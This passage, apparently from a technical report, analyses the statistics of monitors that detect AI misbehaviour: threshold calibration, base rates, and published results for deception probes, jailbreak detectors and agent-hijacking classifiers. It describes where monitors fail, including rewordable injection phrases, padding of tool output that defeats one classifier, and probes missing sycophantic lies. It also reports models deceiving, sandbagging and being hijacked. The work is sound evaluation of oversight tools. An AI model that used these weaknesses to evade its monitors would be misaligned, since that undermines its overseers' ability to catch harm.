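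With fewer negatives, the rule can't certify the rate at any finite threshold. In one of Gao's four settings, the calibration data had only 23 independent negatives, but a limit of 10% requires 29. Gao's procedure then sets an infinite threshold, so the monitor never raises an alarm, and its false-positive rate and recall are both zero.

The number of examples needed also depends on the formula. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) compares the exact calculation with Hoeffding's inequality, a general-purpose bound that needs at least log(1/δ) / (2α²) cases. For the company's 0.08%, Hoeffding's inequality would require about 2.3 million negatives, while the exact calculation requires 3,740.

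### The cost of using the highest score

*Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (Deng, 2026) traces this kind of limit to the statistician Samuel Wilks, who published a paper on required sample sizes in 1941. Nuclear engineers use Wilks' formula to find a safe upper limit from a small number of computer simulations. *Wilks' formula applied to computational tools* attributes the formula's popularity in that field to its simplicity and its fit with existing regulations.

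Tong, Feng and Li extended the method to any classifier that produces a score. They work on Neyman-Pearson classification, where the goal is to keep one kind of error below a fixed limit while making the other as rare as possible. They split the cases in the class whose errors they want to limit, using half to train the classifier and half to set the threshold.

The highest score is usually a stricter threshold than necessary, which lowers a detector's recall. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks’ One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, found that the limit from 59 simulations tends to be well above the 95th percentile it is meant to cover. With 3,740 negatives, the average true false-positive rate is 1/3,741, or 0.027%, about a third of the 0.08% the company can accept. The normal-score detector with an AUROC of 0.95 would catch about 13% of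 positives at 0.027%, compared with 20% at 0.08%.

With more negatives, the company can set a lower threshold. It can use the r-th highest negative score if, with probability at least 95%, at least r of its calibration negatives come from the highest-scoring share α of all negatives. With 37,400 negatives, it could use the 21st-highest score. The average false-positive rate would be 0.056%, and the same detector would catch about 18% of positives. The company must fix r from the sample size before looking at the scores, because searching over many thresholds requires a correction.

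Some papers use a weaker guarantee that needs fewer examples. If the threshold is the highest of m negative scores, the chance that a new negative exceeds it is at most 1/(m + 1), averaged over all the calibration sets that could have been drawn. *Towards Computational Provenance* (2026), which tests a detector for signals carried in generated text, uses 512 scores this way and gets a limit of 1/513, or 0.19%. At 95% confidence, the same scores would give a looser limit of 0.58%.

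To keep the average rate across calibration sets at 0.08%, the company would need 1,249 negatives, but the true rate would exceed 0.08% in about 37% of those sets. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) recommends the stronger guarantee when a single violation has serious consequences and there are enough calibration cases. A company that sets a threshold once and uses it for months should probably choose the stronger guarantee too, because it relies on a single calibration set.

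### Ties and missed positives

The minimum-sample formula remains valid when scores are tied, provided that the detector flags only scores strictly above the threshold. Deng's proof uses the lowest score that at most a share α of negatives exceed. At least a share α of negatives score at or above this value, so the chance that no calibration negative reaches it is at most (1 − α)^m. Flagging scores equal to the threshold would break the guarantee. For example, if a judge gives 3% of negatives its top rating of 10, a calibration set of 299 will almost certainly include a 10, which makes the threshold 10. Flagging scores of 10 would then flag 3% of negatives, exceeding the 1% limit. Flagging only scores above 10 would meet the limit, but the detector would be useless because it would never flag anything.

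The proof uses only the scores of negatives, so it can't guarantee that the detector will catch anything. Deng tested several detectors of manufacturing defects, setting each threshold from 150 images of defect-free products. For one detector, Deng repeated the procedure on three random splits of the data. The AUROC stayed close to 0.974, but the detector caught from 45% to 88% of 33 small defects, depending on the split.

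The company could instead apply the rule to its positives to get a guarantee about recall. With 20 positives, it must flag every session that scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring positive to be 95% confident that recall is at least 80%. For the detector with an AUROC of 0.95, this would typically flag about 31% of negatives, compared with 6.9% at a recall of exactly 80%.

Tong, Feng and Li faced this trade-off with a data set on state-led mass killings, in which only 60 of 6,365 observations preceded a killing. They suggest that political scientists who can accept false alarms on up to 40% of the other observations could aim for 90% confidence of missing at most 20% of the killings.

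A different guarantee limits the share of positives among the cases that the detector lets through. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) applies the minimum-sample formula to this guarantee for content moderation and agent safety. Certifying a 5% error rate at 90% confidence takes at least 45 accepted cases. This guarantee can be uninformative when the behaviour is rare. Only 0.1% of the company's sessions are bad, so a detector that never raises an alarm meets the 5% limit.

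### What counts as one example

The company has to decide whether a false alarm means a wrongly flagged step, session or task. As in the earlier example of a judge that assesses every step, small error rates add up over a session. If a session goes through ten independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a clean session raises at least one alarm with probability 1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%. Gao shows that without assuming independence, the rate for ten checks could be anywhere from 5%, if all the errors fall in the same sessions, to 50%, if no two do.

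The company can avoid this problem by calibrating on the highest score from each session. Each session then counts as one example, however many steps it has. A calibration set of 3,750 steps from 75 sessions contains only 75 examples, which is enough to certify a rate of 3.9% per session but not 0.08%. *Towards Computational Provenance* counts examples the same way. Its 512 scores are the highest from 512 groups, which contain 16,384 outputs in total.

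Repeated runs of one task can make a p-value far too small, and they also weaken a certified false-positive rate. If a researcher's 3,740 negatives are ten runs on each of 374 tasks, with nearly identical scores within each task, the researcher can certify a rate of only about 0.8%. At 80% recall, that guarantees a precision of 9%, compared with 50% if all 3,740 negatives were independent.

Clustering also makes recall less certain. If k runs of the same task tend to get similar scores, the variance of the measured recall grows by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation in detection between two runs of the same task. With ten runs on each of 20 tasks and a correlation of 0.5, the 200 positives provide about as much information as 36 independent ones.

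When each task has ten runs, the researcher can keep one at random to estimate the false-alarm rate for a single run, or take the highest score to estimate the chance that at least one of the ten raises a false alarm. Gao used the highest score for AgentDojo, but also tried calibrating on one run per task. Only four of the ten sets of single runs had enough negatives to certify a false-alarm rate of 5%.

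### When new sessions differ

Even with enough independent examples, a false-positive rate measured on the calibration set may not hold for traffic unlike it. On AgentDojo, Gao used 100 negative cases to set a threshold, with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate was below 8.9%. On new tasks, the monitor flagged 14 of 75 negatives, or 19%. There would be about a 0.2% chance of so many false alarms if both sets came from the same distribution, so the new tasks almost certainly came from a different one.

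By contrast, Deng's one overrun could easily be due to chance. One of six thresholds meant to keep the rate below 10% produced a rate of 12.3%. Each had about a 3% chance of exceeding the limit, so the chance of at least one overrun would be about 17% if the six were independent.

Zhou and Wang tested the effect of new kinds of cases. They set limits on the share of fake images among those a detector accepted, then tested the detector on fakes from image generators missing from the calibration data. With a limit of 20%, the certified threshold never failed when the test included at most one of the three hardest generators. It failed in 21% of tests with two of them and in every test with all three.

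They also tried setting a threshold for each known group and using the strictest one. On simulated data with a 10% limit, this cut failures from 27% to 1%, but the share of cases the detector could accept fell from 62% to 2%. An AI company faces the same problem when it gives an agent new tools or new kinds of customers. It should draw a new calibration set, because a larger sample of old traffic wouldn't help.

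### Synthetic positives

Collecting 200 real positives may take months, so researchers often generate positives by instructing a model to misbehave or by editing clean transcripts. With 2,000 of these, the exact interval around a measured recall of 80% is about 78% to 82%. But this interval is for recall on synthetic misbehaviour. Recall on real misbehaviour may differ, and generating more synthetic examples doesn't make the two more likely to match.

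Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, warn that detectors trained on a fixed set of unsafe examples may generalise poorly, because new attacks and kinds of harm keep appearing. They propose training on safe data alone and flagging whatever looks unusual. Training would then need no unsafe examples, but the company would still need real ones to measure recall.

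A few real positives can reveal a large difference between a detector's recall on synthetic examples and its recall on real ones. If a detector catches 80% of synthetic positives but only 10 of 20 real ones, the exact interval for real recall is 27% to 73%, which excludes 80%. If it catches 14 of the 20, the interval is 46% to 88%, which includes 80%, so the company can't tell whether the synthetic figure is too high. The company should therefore use synthetic positives for training and save the real ones for testing.

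### Fitting the tail of the distribution

A researcher with too few negatives can assume a shape for the score distribution and extrapolate beyond the highest score in the sample. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (Tong, Xia and colleagues, 2018) develops such a method for rare diseases, assuming that the measurements in both classes are normally distributed and vary in the same way. Its motivating example is a lung cancer data set with 31 patients who have the rarer type. The distribution-free rule would need at least 59 to set the threshold, but the normal assumption removes this minimum.

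If the scores are normal, the company's false-positive rate of 0.08% corresponds to a threshold 3.2 standard deviations above the negatives' mean. With only 100 negatives, the mean and standard deviation are uncertain, so the threshold must be about 3.6 estimated standard deviations above the estimated mean to give 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.08%.

The larger risk is that the scores are not normally distributed. Suppose they follow a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, which looks much like a normal distribution in a sample of 100 but produces extreme values more often. A threshold at 3.2 standard deviations would then have a false-positive rate of about 0.5%, six times the target. At 80% recall, precision would be 14% instead of 50%.

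A sample can miss hard negatives entirely. If one session in 200 is authorised security work that scores as high as real misbehaviour, a sample of 100 negatives has a 61% chance of including none. No curve fitted to the scores from such a sample could account for these sessions. Gao avoids extrapolation and sets thresholds only from scores in the calibration data.

### Weighting sampled cases

The company can also label a larger share of sessions from some groups than from others and correct for this with weights. If it reviews one session in ten from a group, each positive it finds there counts as ten. This works for any distribution of scores, provided that every session had a known, non-zero chance of selection and the labels are correct.

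Weighting is most useful for estimating how many positives the detector misses. In the running example, the detector leaves 989,210 sessions unflagged, and 200 of them are positive. A random sample of 5,000 unflagged sessions contains one positive on average, and each positive found represents about 198 missed positives. If the company knows that the detector caught 800 positives, its estimate of recall is 100% if the sample contains no positives, 80% if it contains one, and 67% if it contains two. The estimated number of misses has a standard deviation of about 200, as large as the true number.

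The company can use a second detector to choose which unflagged sessions to review. Suppose the detector picks out 10,000 unflagged sessions that contain 150 of the 200 missed positives. The company could review 1,000 of those and 4,000 of the rest. The standard deviation of the estimate would fall to about 120 with the same number of reviews.

Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 50 positives that both detectors miss. The second sample will probably contain none of them, but if it contains one, that session counts as about 245. The company can't skip this group to get a steadier estimate, because it would then count only the misbehaviour that at least one of its detectors can find.

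## What published detectors reach when false alarms are limited

Several recent studies report what share of the target behaviour a detector catches while its false-positive rate stays below a limit. Readers can use those two figures to calculate the detector's precision at a base rate of 0.1%.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues report one of the strongest results. They trained activation probes on simple data, either contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, or replies from role-play. They then tested the probes in more realistic settings, where the open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies.

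On the company's million sessions, a detector this good would still raise about ten false alarms for every correct alert, a precision of about 9%. The detector in the running example, with 80% recall at the same false-positive rate, has a precision of 7.4%. The 9% estimate depends on the company's harmless sessions resembling the chat data and its bad sessions resembling the deceptive replies in the test.

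### Recall at a fixed limit

Most detectors catch much less than this when false alarms are limited. Gao set thresholds on separate cases to keep false alarms below 5% or 10% with 95% confidence. Two of the four settings had enough data for a clear result. In one, the detector had to recognise high-stakes user messages, and in the other it had to predict whether a small Llama model would refuse a request.

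| Task | Detector reads | AUROC | Recall at the 5% limit | Recall at the 10% limit |
| --- | --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| High-stakes messages | Text | 0.940 | 38% | 67% |
| High-stakes messages | Text and activations | 0.957 | 64% | 74% |
| Refusals | Text | 0.899 | 61% | 74% |
| Refusals | Text and activations | 0.935 | 72% | 78% |

For high-stakes messages, adding activations raised the AUROC by less than 0.02 but raised recall at the 5% false-alarm limit by 26 percentage points. The activations would have seemed hardly worth adding if judged by AUROC alone.

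In the refusal test, 207 of the 969 requests also appeared in the official training data. Recall at the 5% limit was 71% on the other 762, so the overlap explains little of the result.

Gao also tried training the refusal probe to do well only at false-positive rates below 10%. This lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918, but recall at the 10% limit rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. A similar attempt for the 5% limit cut recall from 72% to 57%. Training for low false-positive rates can therefore help, but these two attempts don't show that it does so reliably.

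The AgentDojo result paired an AUROC of 0.922 with none of 38 positive cases caught, but part of that contrast may come from a change of unit. The AUROC measures how well the detector ranks single attempts at a task, whereas each of the 38 cases groups up to ten attempts and takes the highest score. More attempts give a case more chances to raise a false alarm, which pushes the threshold up. Gao's main probe, measured per case throughout, had an AUROC of 0.803 and caught 2 of the 38 at the 5% limit. At the 10% limit it caught 20, but it flagged 19% of negative cases.

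In the remaining setting, where a web agent worked in customer-management software, the probe had an AUROC of 0.874. This setting had only 23 calibration negatives, which was too few to set any threshold (see the previous section).

Jailbreak detectors show the same gap between ranking and recall. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a harmful answer that a model would normally refuse to give. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors that read a model's internals, on four chat models and twelve families of jailbreaks. When thresholds were set to give a 1% false-positive rate on real users' prompts, none of these detectors caught more than 41.6% of jailbreaks, averaged over the families, although their average AUROCs were as high as 0.962.

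For comparison, they included a much simpler detector based on perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model. These are the averages over the twelve families on Llama-2:

| Detector | AUROC | Recall at the 1% limit | Recall at the 5% limit |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Linear probe | 0.950 | 36.3% | 70.5% |
| MTK, which compares a prompt with stored examples | 0.935 | 12.5% | 57.0% |
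| Perplexity | 0.574 | 17.1% | 25.2% |

The perplexity detector's AUROC is barely better than chance, but at the 1% false-alarm limit it catches more jailbreaks than MTK does. It catches every prompt from SAA, a family that puts a harmful request into a template and adds a strange-looking suffix, but it misses most of the fluent jailbreaks. A company with a strict limit on false alarms could reasonably run it alongside the probe.

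MTK has the opposite problem with SAA. On Llama-2 its AUROC for this family is 0.942, but at a false-positive rate of 5.4% it catches only 11% of the prompts. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spreads, that AUROC would give a recall of about 73% at the same false-positive rate. The SAA prompts have such similar scores that nearly all lie just below the threshold, and at a false-positive rate of 7.6% MTK catches every one. When Tehabsim and colleagues removed the suffix from a more varied set of SAA prompts, recall rose from 11% to 94%, so the suffix makes the prompts harder for MTK to detect, although nobody designed it for that purpose.

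### Harmless sessions that look like attacks

A detector's false-positive rate depends on the mixture of negatives it is tested on, and changing that mixture can change precision several-fold. Abbasi and colleagues measured this on AgentDrift, a synthetic benchmark of agent sessions in e-mail, banking, web browsing, coding and medicine. Their test set held 831 hijacked sessions, 600 ordinary ones and 225 hard negatives, which are harmless sessions that resemble attacks. They used the classifier that counts tool calls and measures ten other features of the agent's behaviour, and set its threshold to catch 80% of the hijacked sessions in the training data.

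On the test set, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.879, a recall of 77% and a false-positive rate of 19%. About 80% of its flags were correct, because half of the sessions were attacks. At a base rate of 2%, only 7.6% would be correct, or one in thirteen. The classifier flagged hard negatives more than three times as often as ordinary sessions, so the result also depends on how common they are:

| Negatives | False-positive rate | Precision at a 2% base rate | Precision at a 0.1% base rate |
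| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Ordinary sessions only | 11.8% | 11.7% | 0.65% |
| Test mixture, 27% hard negatives | 19.2% | 7.6% | 0.40% |
| Hard negatives only | 38.7% | 3.9% | 0.20% |

Hard negatives probably make up far less than 27% of real traffic. If one session in 200 were a hard negative, this classifier's false-positive rate would be 11.9%, almost the same as on ordinary sessions alone. The few hard negatives would add little to the many false alarms it already raises on ordinary sessions.

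Hard negatives matter much more for a good detector. Suppose a detector catches 80% of positives and flags 0.05% of ordinary sessions but 40% of hard negatives. At a base rate of 0.1%, its precision without any hard negatives is 62%. If one session in 200 is a hard negative, these sessions produce four fifths of the false alarms, the overall false-positive rate rises to 0.25%, and precision falls to 24%.

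The strong result for deception probes has the same weakness, because Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues measured the 1% false-positive rate on chat that had nothing to do with deception. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that such probes sometimes fire on completely honest replies, and earlier work found that they often flag fiction and role-play. If 5% of a company's sessions involved fiction and the probe flagged a fifth of those, the false-positive rate would rise by one percentage point and precision would roughly halve.

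The classifier flagged 22% of failed attacks, in which an attacker planted an instruction but the agent didn't follow it. These alerts are harder to classify as true or false. A company looking for hijacked agents would call them false, but its security team might be glad to have them. Researchers who report precision should say how they counted such alerts.

### Near-perfect scores from surface clues

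A simple classifier in the same study, which read the full text of each session, had an AUROC of 0.999. At its threshold it caught 76% of the hijacked sessions and flagged none of the 825 negatives. Even taken at face value, this result leaves some doubt about the classifier's use for rare behaviour, because 825 negatives are too few to rule out a false-positive rate of 0.4%. At that rate and a base rate of 0.1%, its precision would be 16%.

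The larger problem is that the classifier could recognise a hijacked session from its template without learning anything about how a hijacked agent behaves. Abbasi and colleagues found that the program that generated AgentDrift had used a different template for each kind of session. For instance, the text "2026" appeared in 74% of the ordinary training sessions and 5% of the hijacked ones.

The researchers then applied this detector to recorded sessions from AgentDojo, where its AUROC was 0.52 and it flagged nothing at its original threshold. The other detectors trained on AgentDrift did no better, with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.51. The same kinds of detector reached 0.74 to 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo, so the sessions did contain information that could separate the two groups.

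In AgentDojo, too, much of the detectable difference between hijacked and ordinary sessions was superficial. Five fixed phrases appeared in 99.6% of the hijacked sessions and in none of the ordinary ones. Searching for these phrases gives an AUROC of 0.998, but they also appeared in 95% of the failed attacks. The search therefore mostly detects attempted attacks, whether or not they succeed, and an attacker could avoid it by rewording the instructions.

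The classifier based on behaviour also relied heavily on the length of the text that tools returned to the agent, which an attacker can control. When the researchers added 1,200 characters to the planted text in each hijacked session, the classifier's recall fell from 77% to 3%. They didn't check whether the longer text would still have hijacked the agent, so the practical risk is uncertain.

AlignmentCheck, the model judge that assesses an agent's actions step by step, did much better on AgentDojo. It was not trained on either benchmark, and its input excludes the text that tools return. Its AUROC was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. The comparison may favour it somewhat, since Meta, which released it, had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo.

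The two versions rank sessions about equally well, but their alerts differ greatly:

| Model that runs AlignmentCheck | Benchmark | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at a 2% base rate |
| --- | --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo | 90% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 88% | 3.8% | 32% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDrift | 85% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 87% | 31.3% | 5.4% |

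The judge on Claude Sonnet 5.5 has by far the best precision on one benchmark and the worst on the other. Even the 32% precision is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 20% to 59%, and it would fall to 2.3% at a base rate of 0.1%.

Few published evaluations would have revealed any of this. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven, and none varied the share of attacks. Six included no test on data from a second source, and the other five ran only a partial test, for example on outside attacks but no harmless sessions.

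### Thresholds that fail on new traffic

A detector can rank cases as well as before and still raise far too many alarms because the scores of harmless cases have shifted. Tehabsim and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. They then applied the thresholds to prompts that real users had sent to chatbots. One detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless user prompts, depending on the chat model.

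With only 200 calibration prompts, chance could plausibly produce a false-alarm rate of up to about 9%, but not 27%. A larger sample of Dolly prompts would not have helped much. Calibrating MTK on equally small samples of real prompts led to fewer false alarms than calibrating it on Dolly, because Dolly prompts are tidier and get lower scores, which makes the threshold too low for ordinary users.

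On a second collection of real prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and chat model exceeded the 5% limit on false alarms. Thresholds set on either collection of real prompts worked better on the other collection than thresholds set on Dolly did, though not perfectly.

Recalibrating on real prompts brought MTK's false-positive rate back to between 3% and 5.4%, but it also exposed how much of the original recall had depended on the low threshold. On Llama-2:

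| Threshold and traffic | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at a 0.1% base rate |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Set on curated prompts, as intended | 96.5% | 5% | 1.9% |
| Set on curated prompts, applied to real ones | 96.5% | 23.6% | 0.4% |
| Set on real prompts, applied to real ones | 57.0% | 5.4% | 1.0% |

A company that relied on the curated test would expect the result in the first row but get the one in the second. The third row fairly represents this detector's performance.

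New tools can similarly degrade detectors of hijacked agents. Abbasi and colleagues trained a small neural network that reads the sequence of tool calls. It outperformed the count-based classifier, with an AUROC of 0.936 and a precision of 24% at a 2% base rate, although it caught 68% of attacks at a threshold meant to catch 80%. When they hid the tool names at test time, as if the agent had received an entirely new set, the AUROC fell to 0.674 and the false-positive rate at the same threshold rose from 4.5% to 74%.

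The network had an input for unknown tools, but no training session had ever used it, so its effect on the score was arbitrary. Randomly replacing a fifth of the tool names with "unknown" during training kept the false-positive rate between 5% and 7% however many names were hidden, without reducing performance on familiar tools. The AUROC still fell, but only to 0.794.

That remedy fixes only one cause of the problem. In another test, the researchers left a whole domain, such as medicine, out of training. A detector that reads each step as text has no untrained input, but its false-positive rate still rose from 0.1% to between 5% and 11% in three of the five domains, and its recall fell to 35% and 62% in the other two.

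Without labels, a company might reset the threshold so that it raises as many alerts on new traffic as the old one did on old traffic. Abbasi and colleagues tried this with 200 unlabelled sessions. It reduced the classifier's false-positive rate in new domains, but only to between 22% and 31%. The neural network's recall at a 2% attack rate fell to between 12% and 27%. Resetting the threshold this way keeps the reviewers' workload steady, but it can't fix a detector that has become worse at ranking sessions on new traffic.

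### Changing the examples inside a detector

Some detectors can perform differently on the same traffic depending on which reference examples they use. MTK scores a prompt by comparing it with a bank of 800 harmless and 800 harmful examples. Tehabsim and colleagues repeatedly drew new banks from the same sources while keeping the test prompts fixed. With false positives limited to 5%, recall for SAA on Mistral, one of the four chat models, ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the draw.

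They also deliberately replaced 200 harmful examples in the bank with prompts that resembled SAA. On Llama-3 this raised recall for SAA from 0.2% to 100%, while average recall for the other eleven families fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral the same change lowered recall for SAA from 44% to 32%, and for the other families from 47% to 10%. A company that adds examples of a newly discovered attack to improve its detector should therefore test it again on all the attacks it could already catch.

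The published version of MTK uses one random draw for each chat model. Of about 50 draws, the published one had the highest average AUROC on three of the models and the second highest on the fourth. Tehabsim and colleagues reach no conclusion about why, but a user who builds a new bank should expect somewhat worse results than the published ones.

### Deception probes and new kinds of deception

Later studies cast doubt on how far deception probes transfer. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on three kinds of deception in Google's Gemma 3 models. In the first, an instruction told the model to answer factual questions falsely. The second used role-play in which a character deceives, and in the third the model contradicted its own apparent belief. These are the AUROCs for the largest model, with 27 billion parameters:

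| Trained on | Tested on false answers | Tested on role-play | Tested on contradicted beliefs |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| False answers | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Each probe is almost perfect on its own kind of deception and mostly useless on the others. An AUROC of 0.15 means that a randomly chosen honest reply scores higher than a randomly chosen deceptive one about 85% of the time. Reversing the scores would make the probe a fairly good detector, but the company would need labelled examples of the new deception to know to reverse them.

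The near-perfect figures are also less impressive than they look. In 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive answers to factual questions, the model answered correctly despite being told to lie, and the probe detected these answers just as well as the real lies. It may have detected an intention to deceive, as Kumar points out, or only the instruction to deceive, which is absent when a model deceives its user on its own initiative.

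Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found similar failures in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the model used in the original study, and not just in Gemma. Their probes transferred well between five kinds of true and false statements, such as definitions, empirical facts and facts about fictional worlds, and also transferred to some of the earlier tests of strategic deception. On sycophantic lies, however, the AUROC was only about 0.55. The researchers collected these lies by asking the model a science question, then asking again on behalf of a supposed expert who preferred a different answer, and keeping the cases where the model changed its answer to agree.

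The probes did equally badly when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. In this test, the researchers counted true statements as lies because the user would expect false ones. One could dispute whether such statements are deceptive. The sycophantic cases are harder to dismiss, because the model abandons its own answer to please the user.

Probes also transferred unreliably in two more studies. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), probes trained on other data had AUROCs of 0.874 and 0.706 on two versions of an insider-trading test and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance. Probes trained on the target data reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869 respectively. Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe on the smaller Gemma 2 9B with the original study's default prompts. Its AUROC was 0.984 on a test in which the model was explicitly prompted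 to lie, but 0.374 on one in which the model lied under pressure about facts it knew.

Probes do much better when their training data is more varied. When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their kinds of deception, it did well on each of them. Kumar found that unusual writing styles, such as pirate talk or slang, could reduce a probe's performance to chance, but adding four styles to the training data raised the average AUROC on four other styles to about 0.98. The activations therefore contain the information a probe needs, but a probe trained on too narrow a set of examples doesn't learn to use it.

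Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes and found that the wording of the training instructions to be honest or dishonest explained 71% of the variation in performance. An instruction about dishonesty under pressure raised the AUROC on their hardest test from 0.374 to 0.697. They chose the best instruction for each test using results from that same test, so the improvement is probably overstated. Even with an AUROC of 0.697, if the scores are roughly normal, the probe would raise hundreds of false alarms for every correct alert at a base rate of 0.1%.

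All these remedies require examples of the kind of deception the company wants to catch, or of something close to it. Further training of the monitored model might also make a probe worse. Probes for ordinary falsehoods had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of Llama's 70B model, but 0.62 in the version trained as a chat assistant.

### What developers report

Developers see far more real traffic than academic researchers do, but they seldom publish enough figures to calculate a detector's precision at a given base rate. For example, OpenAI measured a precision of 81% for its GPT-5 deception judge, but that figure depends on how much of the labelled set was deceptive. At a base rate of 0.1%, precision would be 17% if 2% of the set was deceptive, and 0.4% if half of it was.

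OpenAI's evidence for the monitor of its own staff's coding agents is a comparison with employee reports. According to the trade publication IT Brief UK, the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported and found further incidents that nobody had reported.

This is encouraging because the reports came from real use rather than a designed test. But employees can report only what they notice, so well-hidden sabotage might be missing from the reports, and the incidents they do notice are probably also the easiest for a monitor to catch. Even if the reports were a fair sample, catching 20 out of 20 would show with 95% confidence only that recall was at least 83%.

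### Comparing the detectors and the causes

The studies used different tasks, so their results don't rank the detectors. They do show roughly what precision to expect. This table assumes a base rate of 0.1% and the measured error rates:

| Detector | Negatives in the test | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
| --- | --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Deception probe, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | Unrelated chat | 95–99% | 1% | 9% |
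| Jailbreak probe on Llama-3, Tehabsim and colleagues | Real users' prompts | 42% | 0.4% | 9% |
| High-stakes detector with activations, Gao | Other messages | 64% | 0.7% | 9% |
| Refusal detector with activations, Gao | Requests the model answered | 72% | 2.4% | 2.9% |
| AlignmentCheck on Claude Sonnet 5.5, Abbasi and colleagues | Ordinary AgentDojo sessions | 88% | 3.8% | 2.3% |
| Hijacking classifier, Abbasi and colleagues | Ordinary sessions and hard negatives | 77% | 19.2% | 0.4% |

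The jailbreak probe's precision is especially uncertain because its false-positive rate is based on 2 false alarms in 500 prompts. The exact 95% interval for that rate corresponds to a precision from 3% to 46%.

The low base rate causes by far the largest loss. For every detector, moving from a test set that is half positive to a base rate of 0.1% divides the number of correct alerts per false alert by 999. This drop is not a flaw in the detector, and the company can calculate the resulting ratio in advance from the recall and the false-positive rate.

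The other causes have smaller effects but are harder to predict. Replacing ordinary negatives with hard ones reduces the hijacking classifier's correct alerts per false alert by a factor of 3.3. For MTK on Llama-2, moving from curated prompts to real ones reduces the same ratio by a factor of 4.7. A deception probe applied to a new kind of deception can lose all its correct alerts, because it may rank the deceptive replies below the honest ones.

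These losses multiply. A detector that raised one false alarm for every ten correct alerts on a balanced test would raise about 100 false alarms for every correct alert at a base rate of 0.1%. If a change in traffic then made false alarms 4.7 times as common, the detector would raise about 470 for every correct alert. Recalibrating on the company's own traffic could bring the false-positive rate back down, but as MTK's results show, the detector may then lose much of its recall.

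## When a detector with low precision is still worth using

At a base rate of 0.1%, none of the published detectors compared above would have a precision much over 9%. A company might still accept ten or twelve false alarms for each correct one if checking an alert takes a few minutes and a missed case can do serious damage. Whether a detector is worth using also depends on what the company does after an alert.

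### Break-even precision

Suppose reviewing an alert costs c, and catching a positive prevents a loss of L. The average alert then brings a benefit of precision × L, so reviewing pays for itself if

precision > c / L.

If reviewing an alert costs $20 and catching a bad session prevents a loss of $4,000, the break-even precision is 0.5%. The company's detector in the running example has a precision of 7.4%, far above that. Reviewing its 10,790 alerts costs about $216,000, or $270 for each bad session found, and prevents losses of $3.2 million.

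This is the least-cost threshold from earlier, except that a correct alert now costs c, as a false alert does, instead of nothing. A miss is therefore worse than a correct alert by L − c, so the threshold is c / (c + (L − c)) = c / L.

L is only the loss that a review prevents, which may be much less than the harm the session does. If an agent has already sent out confidential data by the time someone reads the alert, the review may only prevent a repeat. Reviewers also make mistakes, and if they recognise only half of the bad sessions they read, the break-even precision doubles to 1%.

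This calculation should also account for Axelsson's worry that people may stop trusting an alarm. If reviewers became so careless that they recognised only one in 20 bad sessions, the break-even precision would be 10%, and the company's detector would no longer be worth using.

A detector can also be above break-even overall but lose money on its lowest-scoring alerts. The detector with an AUROC of 0.95 has a precision of 1.2% at 80% recall, more than twice the 0.5% needed. But lowering its threshold from 0.005 to 0.0021 adds 120 correct alerts and about 37,000 false ones, a precision of 0.3%. These extra alerts cost about $740,000 to review and prevent $480,000 in losses, so the company should stop at 0.005, where recall is 68%.

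The cost of an alert changes if the company acts on it without a review. Suppose an alert ends the session automatically, and ending a harmless one costs $500 in lost work and annoyed customers. If ending a bad session costs nothing, the break-even precision is 500 / 4,500, or 11%. The detector that was well worth using to select sessions for review would do more harm than good if it ended sessions automatically.

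Anthropic uses one of its detectors in the first way. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe how the company asks Claude to assess, right after each response, whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request. On Claude Fable 5, the detector flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, at a false-positive rate of 1%. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, its precision would be about 7%, almost the same as in the running example. Yet Zhang and colleagues report that since June the detector has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

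The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so it isn't quite recall. Harmful conversations that both detectors miss don't lower it, and those that only self-assessment finds may count as false positives.

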